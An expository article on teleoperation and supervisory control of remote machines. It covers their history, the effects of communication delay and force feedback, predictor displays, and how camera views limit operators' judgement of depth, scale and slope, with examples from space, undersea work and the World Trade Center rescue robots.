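# Teleoperation and supervision of automated systems: how operators perceive and picture a distant environment

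## Being on site, operating remotely and supervising: definitions and history

In teleoperation, a human operator continuously controls a distant machine, sending commands and receiving pictures and other signals through a communication link. In supervisory control, a person gives a machine goals, monitors it while it controls itself for a time, and intervenes when necessary. Both grew out of work that was too dangerous or too costly to do in person, first with radioactive materials in the 1940s, then on the sea floor and in space. People now use them to remove gallbladders, disarm bombs, drive rovers on Mars and carry supplies to soldiers.

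A person can work on site, steer a machine there from somewhere else, or direct a machine that steers itself and follow its progress through data. These arrangements differ in what the person can do and what she can know about the place.

For example, a supply robot might carry water and batteries along two kilometres of farm track, from a store to a group of soldiers in a wood. The robot is an electric vehicle about the size of a ride-on mower. Before it arrives, a driver takes the load up in a pickup. Once it arrives, she sits in a cellar beside the store and steers it by hand, watching video from its front camera. After about a week, the robot has a stored route. She presses a button, the robot drives itself, and her screen shows a symbol moving along a map.

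Both ways of driving the imaginary vehicle are old. In the 1990s the American Tactical UGV (unmanned ground vehicle) programme produced several vehicles that an operator could either drive directly or send from waypoint to waypoint, according to Fong and Thorpe's *Vehicle Teleoperation Interfaces* (2001). MIT Sea Grant's *Telemanipulators for Underwater Tasks* (1976), a brief for marine companies, describes an even older method, in which the operator drives a mechanical arm through a motion once and the arm stores the motion and repeats it.

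| | What the operator does | What she perceives | What she must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site, driving the pickup | Steers, brakes, gets out and clears the way | The surroundings, through eyes, ears, balance and touch | What lies beyond the next bend |
| Steering the robot by camera | Steers and sets the speed for the whole run | Video from the vehicle, with readings such as speed and battery charge | The size and distance of obstacles, the slope, the grip of the ground, anything outside the picture |
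| Supervising the stored route | Chooses the route and limits, starts the run, watches, stops the robot or takes over | Position on a map, speed, battery charge, alerts, pictures on request | Why the robot has slowed, whether the track has changed since she stored the route, whether the absence of an alert means that all is well |

If a fallen branch blocks the track, the driver of the pickup sees it, judges its thickness at a glance, and drags it aside. The remote driver sees it too, if the camera points that way and the light is good, but has to judge from a flat picture whether the vehicle can drive over it. The supervisor may see only that the robot has stopped 900 metres out and that its motors are drawing more current than usual. Deep mud would produce the same readings, and so might a person holding the vehicle back.

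### The terms

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His paper *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, written in about 1987 on research needs for space, defines teleoperation as the extension of a person's sensing and manipulating capability to a remote location. Sheridan uses "teleoperator" for the machine, which has at least artificial sensors, arms and hands, a vehicle to carry them, and communication channels to and from the human operator. According to the website Robotics Through Science Fiction, "teleoperator" historically meant the human, and the machine was called a "telefactor" or, after a short story by Robert Heinlein, a "waldo".

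Sheridan defined telerobotics as a form of teleoperation in which the human acts as a supervisor. The supervisor sends a computer information about goals, constraints, plans and contingencies, along with suggestions and orders. The computer sends back reports of accomplishments and difficulties and, on request, raw sensor data. The machine carries out the task using these instructions and its own sensing and artificial intelligence. Sheridan treated "supervisory control" as mostly synonymous with telerobotics, except that in supervisory control the subordinate machine need not be remote.

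The same paper defines telepresence as an ideal in which the operator receives enough information about the machine and the task, in a natural enough form, to feel physically present at the remote site. A stricter definition also requires the machine's dexterity to match that of the operator's bare hands. According to Sheridan, no system of the time met that standard.

The word "supervisory" is based on an analogy with the workplace, which Brooks and Sheridan (1979) spelled out in *Superman*. A human supervisor plans what subordinates will do, teaches them how, monitors them, corrects them when they fall short, and otherwise trusts them to do the work. In their account, direct control sends the operator's commands straight to the remote arm and the sensor information straight back. Under supervisory control, the operator usually sends a coded instruction, dense with information, which a computer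 at the far end interprets. That computer also handles the details of the movement and relays to the operator only the information considered important for supervision. The supply robot's designer has therefore decided much of what the supervisor will be able to learn about the track before anyone knows what will happen on it.

"Teleoperation" has a wide and a narrow sense, partly because Sheridan used both. His 1995 survey, *Teleoperation, telerobotics and telepresence*, uses the wide sense, with telerobotics as a subclass. In that scheme, a telerobot "acts as a robot for short periods" while a human monitors it and occasionally reprograms it (quoted by Fong, Zumbado and colleagues in *Space Telerobotics*, 2013). In 1992, however, Sheridan had written that "teleoperation" most commonly refers to direct and continuous control. Fong and Thorpe acknowledged this narrow sense but used the word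 for everything from manual to supervisory control. A finding about "teleoperation" may therefore concern a vehicle that avoids obstacles without help. "Telerobot" also varies in meaning, and the National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) applies it to any robot that a human controls at a distance, regardless of how much the robot does alone. In the sections below, "teleoperation" has its narrow sense of continuous human control through a link.

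### Distance and automation are separate

The operator's distance from the machine is separate from how much of the task the machine does alone, and every combination of the two exists.

*Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) takes the Greek prefix *tele*, "distant", to mean any barrier between the user and the work. The barrier may be a wall, a hazard or a difference of scale, so the operator and the robot may share a room, as when a surgeon at a da Vinci console operates by hand on a patient close by. The distance can also be much greater. In 2001 a surgeon in New York manually controlled the ZEUS system to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, relying on vision alone because the instruments returned no sense of force. Police and soldiers also steer bomb-disposal robots by hand, over shorter distances.

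An automated system can be close to the person supervising it. An operator in a control room may supervise a chemical plant next door, and an airline pilot sits inside the machine she supervises. The publisher's description of Sheridan (1992), *Telerobotics, Automation and Human Supervisory Control*, lists aircraft and nuclear power plants among the systems that people control through such technology. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity were both automated and far from their controllers, who sent a sequence of commands from Earth each day and received recorded data in return. Fong and colleagues give this as their example of supervisory control.

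In an essay from about 1985, Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, set out six stages in the development of telerobotics, and their order separates the two quantities neatly:

1. The operator works on the task with her own hands.
2. She works through displays and controls.
3. A computer improves the displays and carries out some commands without checking the result.
4. The computer advises her, and controls the process through its own sensors for short periods.
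5. Distance and a communication channel divide the computing between the operator's end and the machine's end.
6. One person supervises several such machines.

The computer enters at the third stage and an arbitrary distance only at the fifth.

Distinguishing problems of distance from problems of automation matters when interpreting evidence. A remote driver who misjudges the width of a gate has a problem of distance, because she is in full control but cannot see well enough. If a pilot fails to notice what the autopilot is doing, the problem is one of automation, even though she is on board and can see out of the window. The supervisor of the supply robot can have both problems at the same time. Cockpit research is relevant to her attention and trust, but provides little evidence about how well a camera conveys a muddy track.

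### From the hot cell to the supervised machine

Nuclear laboratories of the 1940s needed people to handle material that would injure anyone who touched it. At Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, Raymond Goertz began by defining handling. In *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, he wrote that an object in space has six independent motions: three that move it from place to place and three that turn it. A manipulator needs a seventh motion to take hold of the object.

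Goertz's first manipulators were electric, and the operator started and stopped their motors with an array of on-off switches. According to Niemeyer and colleagues, they were slow and awkward and gave the operator no feel. Goertz then built pairs of mechanically connected arms. The operator moved one arm, the "master", and the other, the "slave", copied it on the far side of a shielding wall. Martin and Hamel (1984), in *Joining Teleoperation with Robotics for Advanced Manipulation in Hostile Environments*, date the first such pair to 1948. Steel tapes joined the arms and carried forces in both directions, so the operator felt any resistance the slave met. The operator watched the work through a leaded-glass window.

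This operator still perceived nearly all of the scene, because she saw it directly and felt it through metal. Each later increase in distance replaced one of these natural channels with an artificial one.

Teleoperation systems relayed touch before sight. In 1954 Goertz built an electric master-slave pair in which motors reproduced the forces, so an electric cable could replace the tapes connecting the arms and the slave could move about. NASA's *Improved Electromechanical Master-Slave Manipulator* (1968), a brief on a later arm from Goertz's group, describes an operator who could choose to feel all of the load, half of it or a fifth. It also identifies viewing as the main limit on the distance between the two arms. Closed-circuit television removed the need for a line of sight, and the group found advantages in "head controlled" television, in which the camera turns as the operator turns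 her head.

Working through the artificial channels took much longer than doing the job directly. In Martin and Hamel's comparison, operators took eight times as long with two arms that returned forces to them, 16 times as long with one such arm, and 60 to 80 times as long with a joystick-controlled arm that gave no sense of force. Such ratios depend heavily on the task. In the undersea comparisons that MIT Sea Grant collected, relatively crude manipulators took 1.3 times as long as a diver to tap holes and 30 times as long to connect and disconnect close-fitting parts. Overall, they took about four times as long.

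Companies and navies accepted such losses under water because diving was so dangerous. The same brief cites a British report that put deaths among North Sea divers at 10 per 1,000 a year, 33 times the rate in coal mining. A crewed submersible reduced the exposure, but the person inside was only partly on site. Brooks and Sheridan pointed out that he cannot touch, hear or handle anything outside except through equipment, so his contribution is his view of the scene. If a camera could send that view to the surface, they argued, he might as well be on the surface too.

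An accident in 1966 had already shown the practical value of remote operation. The United States had lost a hydrogen bomb in the sea off Palomares, Spain, and it lay on a slope at the edge of an undersea canyon with its parachute drifting in the current. The crewed submersible Alvin became entangled while attaching a marker, then got free. After that, Alvin stayed at a distance, and a remotely controlled vehicle, CURV I, attached the lines and raised the bomb.

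In space, operators had to deal with communication delays as well as the difficulties of sight and touch. Laboratory experiments and the Surveyor lunar lander had revealed the problem of delay by the mid-1960s. In 1967 William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed that a human supervise a subordinate computer, which could finish small tasks alone without waiting for an answer from Earth at every movement. Direct driving continued, however, and Soviet operators on Earth drove the rover Lunokhod 1 for 10,540 metres across the moon in the eleven months after it landed in November 1970.

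*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review for the US Navy, brought together undersea and space research. It covered sensors, communication, control hardware and programming languages, but focused mainly on how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. Later researchers widely used a scale of automation levels drawn from it.

A year later, Brooks's system SUPERMAN implemented the idea. To teach it to unscrew a nut, the operator placed the gripper on the nut and pressed a button to record the position. She then entered commands to grasp, turn through 180 degrees and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt and the program repeated the sequence. Otherwise, the nut was free. After that, she only had to bring the gripper to a nut and start the program. Brooks and Sheridan found that, even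 with no delay and good visibility, supervisory control could improve performance over every form of manual control they tried except Goertz's arrangement, a master-slave arm that returned forces to the operator's hand.

According to Sheridan, people automate what they understand and can predict, and hope that the human supervisor will take care of the rest. Much of the rest still requires manual control. By 2016, robots under human supervision had spread to many applications (Sheridan, 2016, *Human–Robot Interaction*). But Argonne National Laboratory, where Goertz had worked, was still building remote-controlled arms. *Argonne's New Dual-Armed Telerobotic System for Hazardous Waste Cleanup Successfully Demonstrated* (Argonne National Laboratory, 2024) reports tests of a pair for handling nuclear material, the same kind of work that Goertz had started with.

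## How direct remote control works and what delay does to it

A person picking up a cup moves her hand, sees the result and corrects the next movement. An operator steering a distant machine does the same, but every piece of equipment between her and the machine adds delay.

### The control loop

RoboSally, an experimental robot for bomb disposal, has two arms, two five-fingered hands and a four-wheeled base. Tunstel, Wolfe and colleagues (2013), in *Recent Enhancements to Mobile Bimanual Robotic Teleoperation*, describe how a person controls the arms:

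1. The operator reaches out. Motion trackers on her arms and torso, and a glove on each hand, measure the movement.
2. A computer encodes the measurements as angles for the robot's joints.
3. A wireless link carries the angles to the robot.
4. Motors turn the joints.
5. Two cameras in the robot's head record the scene, and sensors in its fingertips register contact.
6. The link carries the pictures and contact signals back.
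7. A head-mounted display gives each eye its own picture, and small actuators on the operator's fingertips press or vibrate.
8. The operator compares the result with what she intended, and moves again.

A second loop of the same form runs through her neck, because the robot's cameras turn when she turns her head.

The round-trip delay is the time from giving a command to seeing its result. It includes the signal's travel time, the processing at both ends and the lag of the machinery. For the supply robot on its farm track, travel time hardly matters, since radio crosses two kilometres in less than a hundredth of a millisecond. Nearly all the delay comes from the camera, the video compression, the network equipment and the screen. In space and under water, the signal's travel time can make up most of the delay.

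If the supply robot moves at 2 metres per second and the round-trip delay is half a second, it rolls one metre between the driver's command and the first picture of its effect. Over a link to the moon, with a delay of about 2.6 seconds, it would roll more than five metres.

### Position, rate and force

Under position control, the machine copies the position of the operator's hand. If she moves her hand ten centimetres, the remote arm moves ten centimetres, or some fixed multiple of that. Goertz's master-slave arms worked this way. Under rate control, the displacement of her hand sets a speed, so a joystick held halfway forward keeps a vehicle rolling until she lets it return to the centre. Rate control suits vehicles, because they travel much farther than a hand can reach, and hand controllers with a short range of motion. The National Research Council describes a magnetically levitated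 controller of this second kind, which works in rate mode for large movements and in proportional mode for fine ones.

Under rate control, a vehicle keeps moving at the last commanded speed until a correction reaches it, so an error grows with every second of delay. Under position control, the arm stops when the operator's hand stops, but she has to hold it still while she waits.

Neither method by itself lets her feel what the machine is touching. She also needs force feedback from motors in the master arm, like those in Goertz's electric pair. According to Sheridan, a system can measure the force with strain gauges in the slave's wrist, from the difference in position between master and slave, or from the current or hydraulic pressure in the slave's actuators. Force feedback gives the overall push and twist on the hand, but touch, the pattern of pressure across the skin, needs other sensors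 and a different display. The operator also feels the weight, springiness and friction of the two arms, which can mask the forces from the task.

Operators who lack force feedback can jam the remote arm without noticing. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, switched off the force feedback on a master-slave arm from Argonne. His subjects sometimes lowered the master too far, so that the slave's jaws pressed hard against the table and could not slide in any direction. Because they could not feel the pressure, they sometimes spent several moves trying to shift the arm.

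### When force arrives late

Force feedback works well only if it is quick. With no delay, an operator who pushes a remote arm against a wall feels the resistance at the moment of contact, and it stops her hand. If the force comes a second late, her hand has already moved further and the arm is pressing harder than she intended. The master's motors then push her hand back. The arm comes off the wall, but she still feels the push for another second, so her hand retreats too far. When the push ends, her own steady pressure moves her hand forward and drives the arm into the wall again.

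Some simple mathematics shows why the swings can grow. Let *x* be the distance of her hand from its balance point, *v* its velocity, *k* the stiffness of the contact and *d* the round-trip delay. The force on her hand depends on where the hand was one delay earlier:

force = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

If the delay is short compared with the swing, the earlier position is roughly *x* − *v* · *d*, which gives:

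force ≈ −*k* · *x* + *k* · *d* · *v*

The first term pushes the hand back towards balance, as a spring would. The second pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Friction in the master arm and the damping of the operator's own muscles oppose the movement with a force −*b* · *v*. Once *k* · *d* is greater than *b*, each oscillation is larger than the last. A stiff object is therefore harder to touch steadily than a soft one, and a longer delay increases the difficulty with both.

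Sheridan reports that both theory and experiment show that continuous force feedback to the hand on the control does not work with a time delay. Two German space experiments show the effect of delay. Niemeyer and colleagues describe ROTEX, a robot that flew on the space shuttle in 1993. Its round-trip delay was six to seven seconds, so its designers could not include force feedback in the control loop. ROKVISS, an arm on the outside of the International Space Station from 2004 to 2010, had a direct radio link with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, and its operators on the ground received detailed force feedback. On computer networks, delays also vary and some data never arrive. Either problem can easily destabilise a force loop unless the designers take countermeasures.

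Delayed force feedback can also mislead operators about what they are handling. In *Framework for Human Haptic Perception With Delayed Force Feedback*, Fu, van Paassen and colleagues found that delay made people underestimate the stiffness, mass and damping of a remote environment, and also feel damping or stiffness that it did not have.

Sheridan suggested a compromise in which the system would briefly feed back only sudden or unusually large forces to the operator's hand, and would weaken or cut off her commands while it did so. The master would then return to its position at the start of the event. Black proposed displaying the force on a screen, which would warn the operator without pushing on her hand.

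### Move and wait

With delayed vision, unlike delayed force, the operator can decide to hold still until the result appears. William Ferrell studied how people cope with delayed vision in his MIT thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964), and in an article of the same title a year later. He used a deliberately simple position-controlled arm that could move in two directions and close its jaws. In a test he ran with Sheridan, people had to grasp a small block with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. They could see the remote arm clearly but not the master.

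Ferrell's subjects completed even tasks that required considerable accuracy. They made a move without feedback, stopped, waited one delay period to see where the arm had gone, and then made the next move. They did this so consistently that he could predict task times. The time also rose linearly with an index of difficulty, the logarithm of the ratio of distance moved to permitted error. Under such a rule, reducing the permitted error from 8 millimetres to 4 adds as much time as reducing it from 4 to 2.

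Counting the waits gives an approximate formula for the completion time. Let *T*₀ be the time that the task takes without delay, and suppose that the operator divides it into *N* separate moves. The moves themselves still take about *T*₀ in all. After each one she waits for the round-trip delay *d*, then needs a reaction time *r* to judge the result and act on it. The total is therefore:

*T* = *T*₀ + *N*(*d* + *r*)

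A task of ten moves might take 10 seconds without delay. Light takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the moon and back, and Sheridan and Ferrell put the operator's reaction time at 0.2 seconds. The operator waits and reacts once per move, which adds 28 seconds and brings the total to 10 + 10 × 2.8 = 38 seconds. Black gives a delay of five to six seconds for a signal that passes through relay satellites. With a delay of 5.5 seconds, the same task takes 67 seconds. An arm that moves twice as fast would save only 5 seconds in either case, while halving the number of moves would save 14 seconds over the direct link and more than 28 over the relayed one.

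Black tested whether Ferrell's results would hold for an arm that moved as freely as a human one. He delayed the camera's picture by 3.5 seconds by threading a videotape through two recorders, the first to record the picture and the second to play it back. Three students with no experience of remote manipulators practised for four and a half hours, then performed 360 trials. They stacked two blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and placed a plate with a hole over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version.

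All the students moved and waited, although nobody had told them to and none of them knew the earlier studies. Their first moves were too large in every direction and became more accurate with practice. The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it, and the average time again rose linearly with the average number of waits. By the formula, a five-second task that takes 50 seconds with the delay includes about 12 waits. Black pointed out that the factor of ten applies only to this delay, and three students are a small sample. But the agreement between two very different arms is good evidence for the main idea behind the formula, that the number of waits largely determines the time.

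Black's detailed timings show that, with the delay, the students spent a smaller share of the total time carrying an object across the table and a larger share putting it exactly in place. When they lowered the plate over the peg, a tighter hole made a clear difference to positioning time only with the delay.

Part of the trouble was judging depth in the flat television picture. The students at first relied on shadows, then learned to move the object quickly back and forth around its target until they could see that it was in line. This worked very well without delay but was impossible with it, and they often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it, believing that it was directly above. Delay therefore took away a way of judging depth as well as slowing the students down, and the formula includes this loss only indirectly, as extra moves.

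They also found it hard to keep still. Breathing alone could shift the master enough to spoil a precise alignment during a 3.5-second wait, and Black recommended a brake the operator could work with her fingertips. A rate-control joystick avoids this problem if a spring returns it to the centre, because the operator can let go.

Operators have switched to moving and waiting at delays as short as a quarter of a second. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study aimed at telesurgery, participants guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began moving and waiting in the early trials, so the researchers imposed a time limit and a set pace to prevent this.

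The strategy depends on the scene not changing while the operator waits. A block on a table or a parked supply robot stays where it is, but a submersible in a current drifts and a patient may bleed.

Variable delay, or jitter, makes it harder to know how long to wait. If the delay is usually 0.3 seconds but sometimes one second, an operator who always waits 0.3 seconds will occasionally mistake an old picture for the result of her last move. She may then correct an error she has already corrected. To be safe, she has to wait one second every time, so the longest likely delay sets her pace even when the average is much shorter.

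### Predictor displays

An operator could make fewer stops if she saw the probable result of a command before the picture of the actual result arrived. A predictor display calculates the probable result from her commands and a model of the machine, and draws it over the delayed picture.

In the late 1970s, Verplank simulated an especially slow case in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*. A submersible without a cable has to communicate by sound, which takes about a second to travel 5,000 feet through water. Verplank assumed that the sound link would need another eight seconds to send one coarse picture. Each picture was nine seconds old when the operator received it, and her response took another second to reach the vehicle. She kept steering by the same picture for eight more seconds, so the delay between the vehicle taking the picture and receiving her commands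 grew from ten seconds to 18.

In the simulation, people used a joystick to steer along two ridges in computer-drawn terrain. The predictor, a square representing the vehicle, moved across the still picture as soon as they moved the stick. A second, stationary symbol marked where the next picture would be taken from, which reduced people's considerable confusion about how the view would change. Without the predictor, they could keep track of a ridge only at extremely low speed, and following one ridge took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With it, they moved almost continuously and finished both ridges in three minutes, using 23 pictures.

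Verplank also found, unexpectedly, that when pictures arrived every eight seconds, a short move did not appear in the next one. The camera had taken that picture before the command arrived, so the operator had to wait for the one after it. When she could request pictures instead, she moved, stopped and asked for one. She finished the course in about the same time with a third to half as many pictures.

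He called these results preliminary, and the simulation favored the predictor because the vehicle responded very simply to commands and no current pushed it off course. A predictor is only as accurate as its model of the machine, and it cannot show anything new in the surroundings. On the farm track, the symbol for the supply robot would pass straight through a branch that had fallen since the last picture.

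Submarine crews were the first to use predictor displays, and NASA considered them for driving uncrewed vehicles on the moon before it sent astronauts. Later versions drew a stick figure of a robot arm over the delayed video. Sheridan reported in about 1987 that the overlay gave operators more confidence in each movement and saved several rounds of moving and waiting, though nobody had yet made the technique work for an arm on a moving vehicle. In 1993, ROTEX's operators used predictive displays to cope with the delay that had ruled out force feedback.

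### From delay to supervisory control

Engineers can shorten the delay in electronics, but not the time light takes to reach the moon. They can also reduce *N*, the number of times the operator has to stop and look. In *Supervisory control of manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a subordinate computer at the remote site, which reduces *N*. The computer closes the loop there by comparing its own sensor readings with the goal and correcting the arm, so the operator waits once per task instead of once per move.

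Suppose the operator in the ten-move example can replace the ten moves with two instructions, such as grasping a block and placing it on another. If the machine moves as fast as she would, the time over the Earth–Moon link falls from 38 seconds to about 16. The saving grows with distance. With a round-trip delay of ten minutes, the waiting alone would fall from 100 minutes to 20. Niemeyer and colleagues say that Mars rovers use supervisory control because the delay is several minutes.

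The formula leaves out the time the operator needs to work out and enter an instruction, which could cancel the gain on a short task or a fast link. It also assumes the machine succeeds. If the block slips from the jaws, the remote computer has to detect the slip and respond, because the operator will see it too late to catch the block. According to Sheridan, a computer at the remote site is useful for this even when the link has no delay, since preventing a collision or a dropped object can require reacting faster than a distant person can.

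## What a camera feed leaves out of a distant place

Even over a link with no delay, the driver of the supply robot would know less about the farm track than the driver of the pickup. The camera does not capture some things, such as the tilt of the ground under the wheels. Other things appear in the picture but without a sense of scale, because her body is not there to measure them against.

### What a person on site uses

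A person looking straight ahead sees across about 180 degrees. Only the centre of her view is sharp, but a movement at the edge is enough to make her turn her eyes or head. A camera with a 60-degree field of view cuts off the edges, so an operator watching the feed misses movements there that would have prompted her to look elsewhere.

A driver on site has several ways of judging depth. Her two eyes receive slightly different pictures. When she moves, near objects shift across her view faster than distant ones, an effect called motion parallax, and her muscles and the balance organs of her inner ear register how she moved. Video from a single moving camera still contains the parallax, but a remote driver feels none of the movement that produced it. She has to rely more on cues that also work in a painting, such as overlap, shadow, converging lines and the sizes of familiar objects.

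In 2002 Tittle, Roesler and Woods named the difficulty of perceiving a distant place through a camera the "remote perception problem". Butler (2008), in *Perceiving Aperture Widths During Teleoperation*, explains their argument that a robot's camera breaks the link between perceiving and acting. Someone walking through a room judges gaps and steps relative to her own body, but a remote operator has to judge them relative to the robot's body, from a camera at an unfamiliar height.

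Camera height matters because, on level ground, the horizon crosses objects at the height of the viewpoint. If a driver's eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground, a post that just reaches the horizon is 1.6 metres tall. If the robot's camera is at 40 centimetres, a 40-centimetre stump also reaches the horizon, and a driver who relied on her usual eye height would think it was four times its real height. She could misjudge speed in the same way, because how fast the ground flows through the picture depends on speed divided by camera height. Moving at 2 metres per second with the camera at 40 centimetres produces the same flow as moving at 8 metres per second with it at 1.6 metres.

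People rely on their usual eye height. In a 1987 experiment by Mark, which Butler describes, participants stood on blocks 10 centimetres thick and judged the highest seat they could sit on. At first they answered as if they were still at their normal height. Their answers improved over the trials, probably because they walked around on the blocks in between.

A driver in a pickup can hear a wheel spinning and feel the vehicle lean. A remote driver can't feel the vehicle tilt and may not notice a slope at all. *Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006), a review for the US Army, describes accidents at Sandia National Laboratories in which operators mistook evenly sloping ground for level ground and realized their mistake only when their vehicles rolled over.

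### The keyhole effect: width against detail

The keyhole effect is the loss of context when a person sees a scene through one narrow view at a time. Robot handlers often call the experience a "soda straw", according to *Overcoming the Keyhole in Human-Robot Coordination*. A wider lens lets in more of the scene but spreads the same number of pixels over it.

Suppose that the supply robot's camera produces an image 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, and that a person half a metre wide is standing 200 metres away. From the camera, that person is 0.143 degrees wide. The number of pixels across the person is:

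640 × 0.143 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.5

When the camera covers 60 degrees, the driver cannot tell a distant person from a fence post. If she zooms in to 6 degrees, the person is about 15 pixels wide and she may recognise a human shape, but the picture now covers a strip only 21 metres wide at that distance instead of 231. She needs ten such views to search the original 60 degrees. If she spends five seconds on each, she has not looked at the first for 45 seconds by the time she finishes the tenth.

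The operator also has to remember earlier views and fit them together. Chen and colleagues cite research on change blindness, people's failure to notice differences between successive views. The research suggests that an operator may miss something that changed while she was looking elsewhere.

A camera with more pixels could show a wide view in detail, if the link could carry the data. To put 15 pixels across the person in a 60-degree view, the image would have to be 6,400 pixels wide. It would contain a hundred times as many pixels as an image 640 pixels wide with the same proportions. Before compression, the data rate is the number of pixels per frame multiplied by the bits per pixel and the frames per second. On a limited link, a designer who wants a sharper picture may therefore have to accept fewer frames per second.

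Chen and colleagues collected experiments on how far the frame rate can fall:

| Task | Frames per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a ground vehicle | 30 reduced to 7.5 | No loss of driving performance |
| Driving a robot around a course | 2, 4, 8 and 16 | At the low rates, such as 2 and 4, longer times and a higher workload; no significant difference in navigation errors or in identifying targets |
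| Tracking | 28, 14, 7, 3, 2 and 1 | No significant loss at 14; worse at 7 and below |
| Remote handling | 5 to 6, and below 3 | Significantly worse at 5 to 6; almost impossible below 3 |

The researchers in the second experiment recommended at least eight frames per second for driving ground robots. According to other work in the review, people begin to misjudge speed and motion at about ten. Reducing the rate from 30 to 7.5 allows four times as many pixels per frame at the same data rate, which doubles the detail in each direction. The person 200 metres away would then be 3 pixels wide instead of 1.5, so the driver would still have to zoom in.

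A narrow view affects steering as well as searching. To steer through a bend, drivers look at the point where the inside edge of the road seems to turn, and they need to find it one to two seconds before they reach the bend. If the camera's view is narrow, that point may be outside the picture. Drivers with a restricted view also have more trouble judging their speed and the time left before a collision, and they often start to turn too early.

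Widening a camera's view while keeping the screen the same size compresses the image. In one of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, drivers with a wide view felt that they were going faster and usually slowed down. The distortion and lower resolution made driving and finding objects more demanding, and drivers had more symptoms of motion sickness. However, the wide view helped them plan on a map and imagine the scene from other directions. The experimenters suggested normally giving drivers an undistorted, life-size picture and letting them change the field of view electronically.

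### Robots in the rubble of the World Trade Center

The search of the World Trade Center after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue, and the first chance to study people and robots working together in a real rescue. Casper and Murphy (2003) analysed the data in *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response*.

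*Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) reports that teams took robots out eight times between 11 and 21 September but used them on only four of those occasions, in eight voids. Most of the voids were less than a metre wide, and some were still on fire or at risk of collapse. A search camera on a pole reached about 2 metres into the rubble, while the robots routinely went in 5 to 20 metres. They found several sets of human remains but no survivors.

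The model used most often was the size of a shoebox and ran on tracks. It had a colour camera and two-way sound, and the operator steered it through a cable. The robot had no instruments to measure its tilt, the distance it had travelled or the temperature.

Loose paper filled many of the voids, and the robots sank into it. On average, something blocked the camera for 18% of each run. One robot got stuck on a metal rod, and its operator could not work out from the video why it had stopped. According to Chen and colleagues, operators also did not realise that a surface was sloping until their robots flipped or rolled.

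Operators also struggled to judge scale. They could not tell whether a robot would fit through an opening or get over an obstacle, and Butler recounts that they had trouble distinguishing a twisted piece of metal from a firefighter's boot. In an ordinary building, they could have roughly judged size by comparison with a nearby door or chair, but the collapse had destroyed or deformed such objects.

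Sometimes the camera recorded the necessary information but nobody recognised it at the time. Gomer (2007), in *Radial Outflow in Teleoperation*, reports that people were still finding previously unseen objects in the recordings five months later. The operators had worked in difficult conditions, and disaster responders commonly get little sleep. Researchers cannot tell from the site evidence how much each difficulty contributed or how large the operators' errors were. The police did not allow the team to film the surroundings, so researchers generally had no outside view to compare with the robot's.

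### Judging size, distance and gaps

Researchers at Clemson University studied errors in judging size and distance under controlled conditions to find out whether moving the camera could restore the missing depth. As a camera approaches objects, their images expand, and the image of a near object expands faster than that of a distant one. If the viewer knows how the camera is moving, the rate of expansion indicates the distance.

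In the first of these studies, which Gomer describes, Dash (2004) put a camera on an industrial robot arm and pointed it at white squares in a black space, 75 to 175 centimetres away. He chose the sizes so that a large, distant square could look the same on the screen as a small, near one. Participants moved the camera back and forth using a keyboard, a joystick or head movements. In all three conditions, their estimates rose by about 0.6 centimetres for each extra centimetre of real distance. With training and feedback on their answers, they could therefore use the square's expansion on the screen to judge distance. In a separate experiment with neither training nor feedback, people could not judge distance in any of the conditions.

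Gomer put a camera on a small tracked robot and tested 12 people with white cubes against a black background. Each participant drove the robot forward 30 centimetres and estimated the size of a cube. The experimenter then showed her a length on a pulley device, and she drove the robot until the camera was that far from the cube. In one session the camera was fixed in place on the robot, and in the other it could slide back and forth.

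Participants judged size badly. Their estimates rose by only about 0.4 centimetres for each additional centimetre of real size, and mostly followed the size of the image on the screen. They judged distance much better. The distance they set rose by about 1.15 centimetres for each centimetre requested, and image size had little influence on it. The sliding camera helped with neither task. Gomer suggests that driving the robot had already provided enough image expansion to judge distance. He gave feedback throughout, so the result applies to people who were learning from their errors. His camera also had a resolution of only 320 by 240 pixels.

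A driver often has to judge whether the robot will fit through a gap. Butler summarises an experiment by Fune, Moore and colleagues (2006) in which people watched a robot approach a gap and said whether it could pass. The robot needed 58 centimetres. On average, people accepted gaps as narrow as 47.8 centimetres with a low camera and about 51 centimetres with a middle or high one. The low position, which is common on rescue robots, was the worst, but at every camera height people would have driven the robot into gaps that were too narrow.

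Butler then tested whether seeing part of the robot would help. Thirty-two people watched recorded video of gaps between 15 and 105 centimetres wide and reproduced each width on a pulley device. Half of them could see the front of the robot in the picture. The others saw only the gap, and on average judged the gaps to be about 5 centimetres wider than the first half did. According to the lines Butler fitted to the answers, people who could see the robot would judge a gap exactly as wide as the robot, 39.5 centimetres, to be 39 centimetres. People who could not see it would judge the same gap to be 44 centimetres, and so would think the robot had room to spare when it had none.

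Butler found that it made no difference whether the video showed the robot approaching the gap or standing still. But she mixed the two kinds of video in the same session, so participants may have applied what they learned from one to the other.

Butler's participants judged size far better than Gomer's, probably because of the surroundings. Gomer's cubes appeared against a black background, with nothing nearby for comparison. Butler's gap was in a well-lit room beside a wall of regular concrete blocks, and several participants said they had used the curtain around the gap as a guide. Rubble has few such guides, so the 5-centimetre error may understate how hard it is to fit a robot through an opening at a disaster site.

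### Simple additions to the picture

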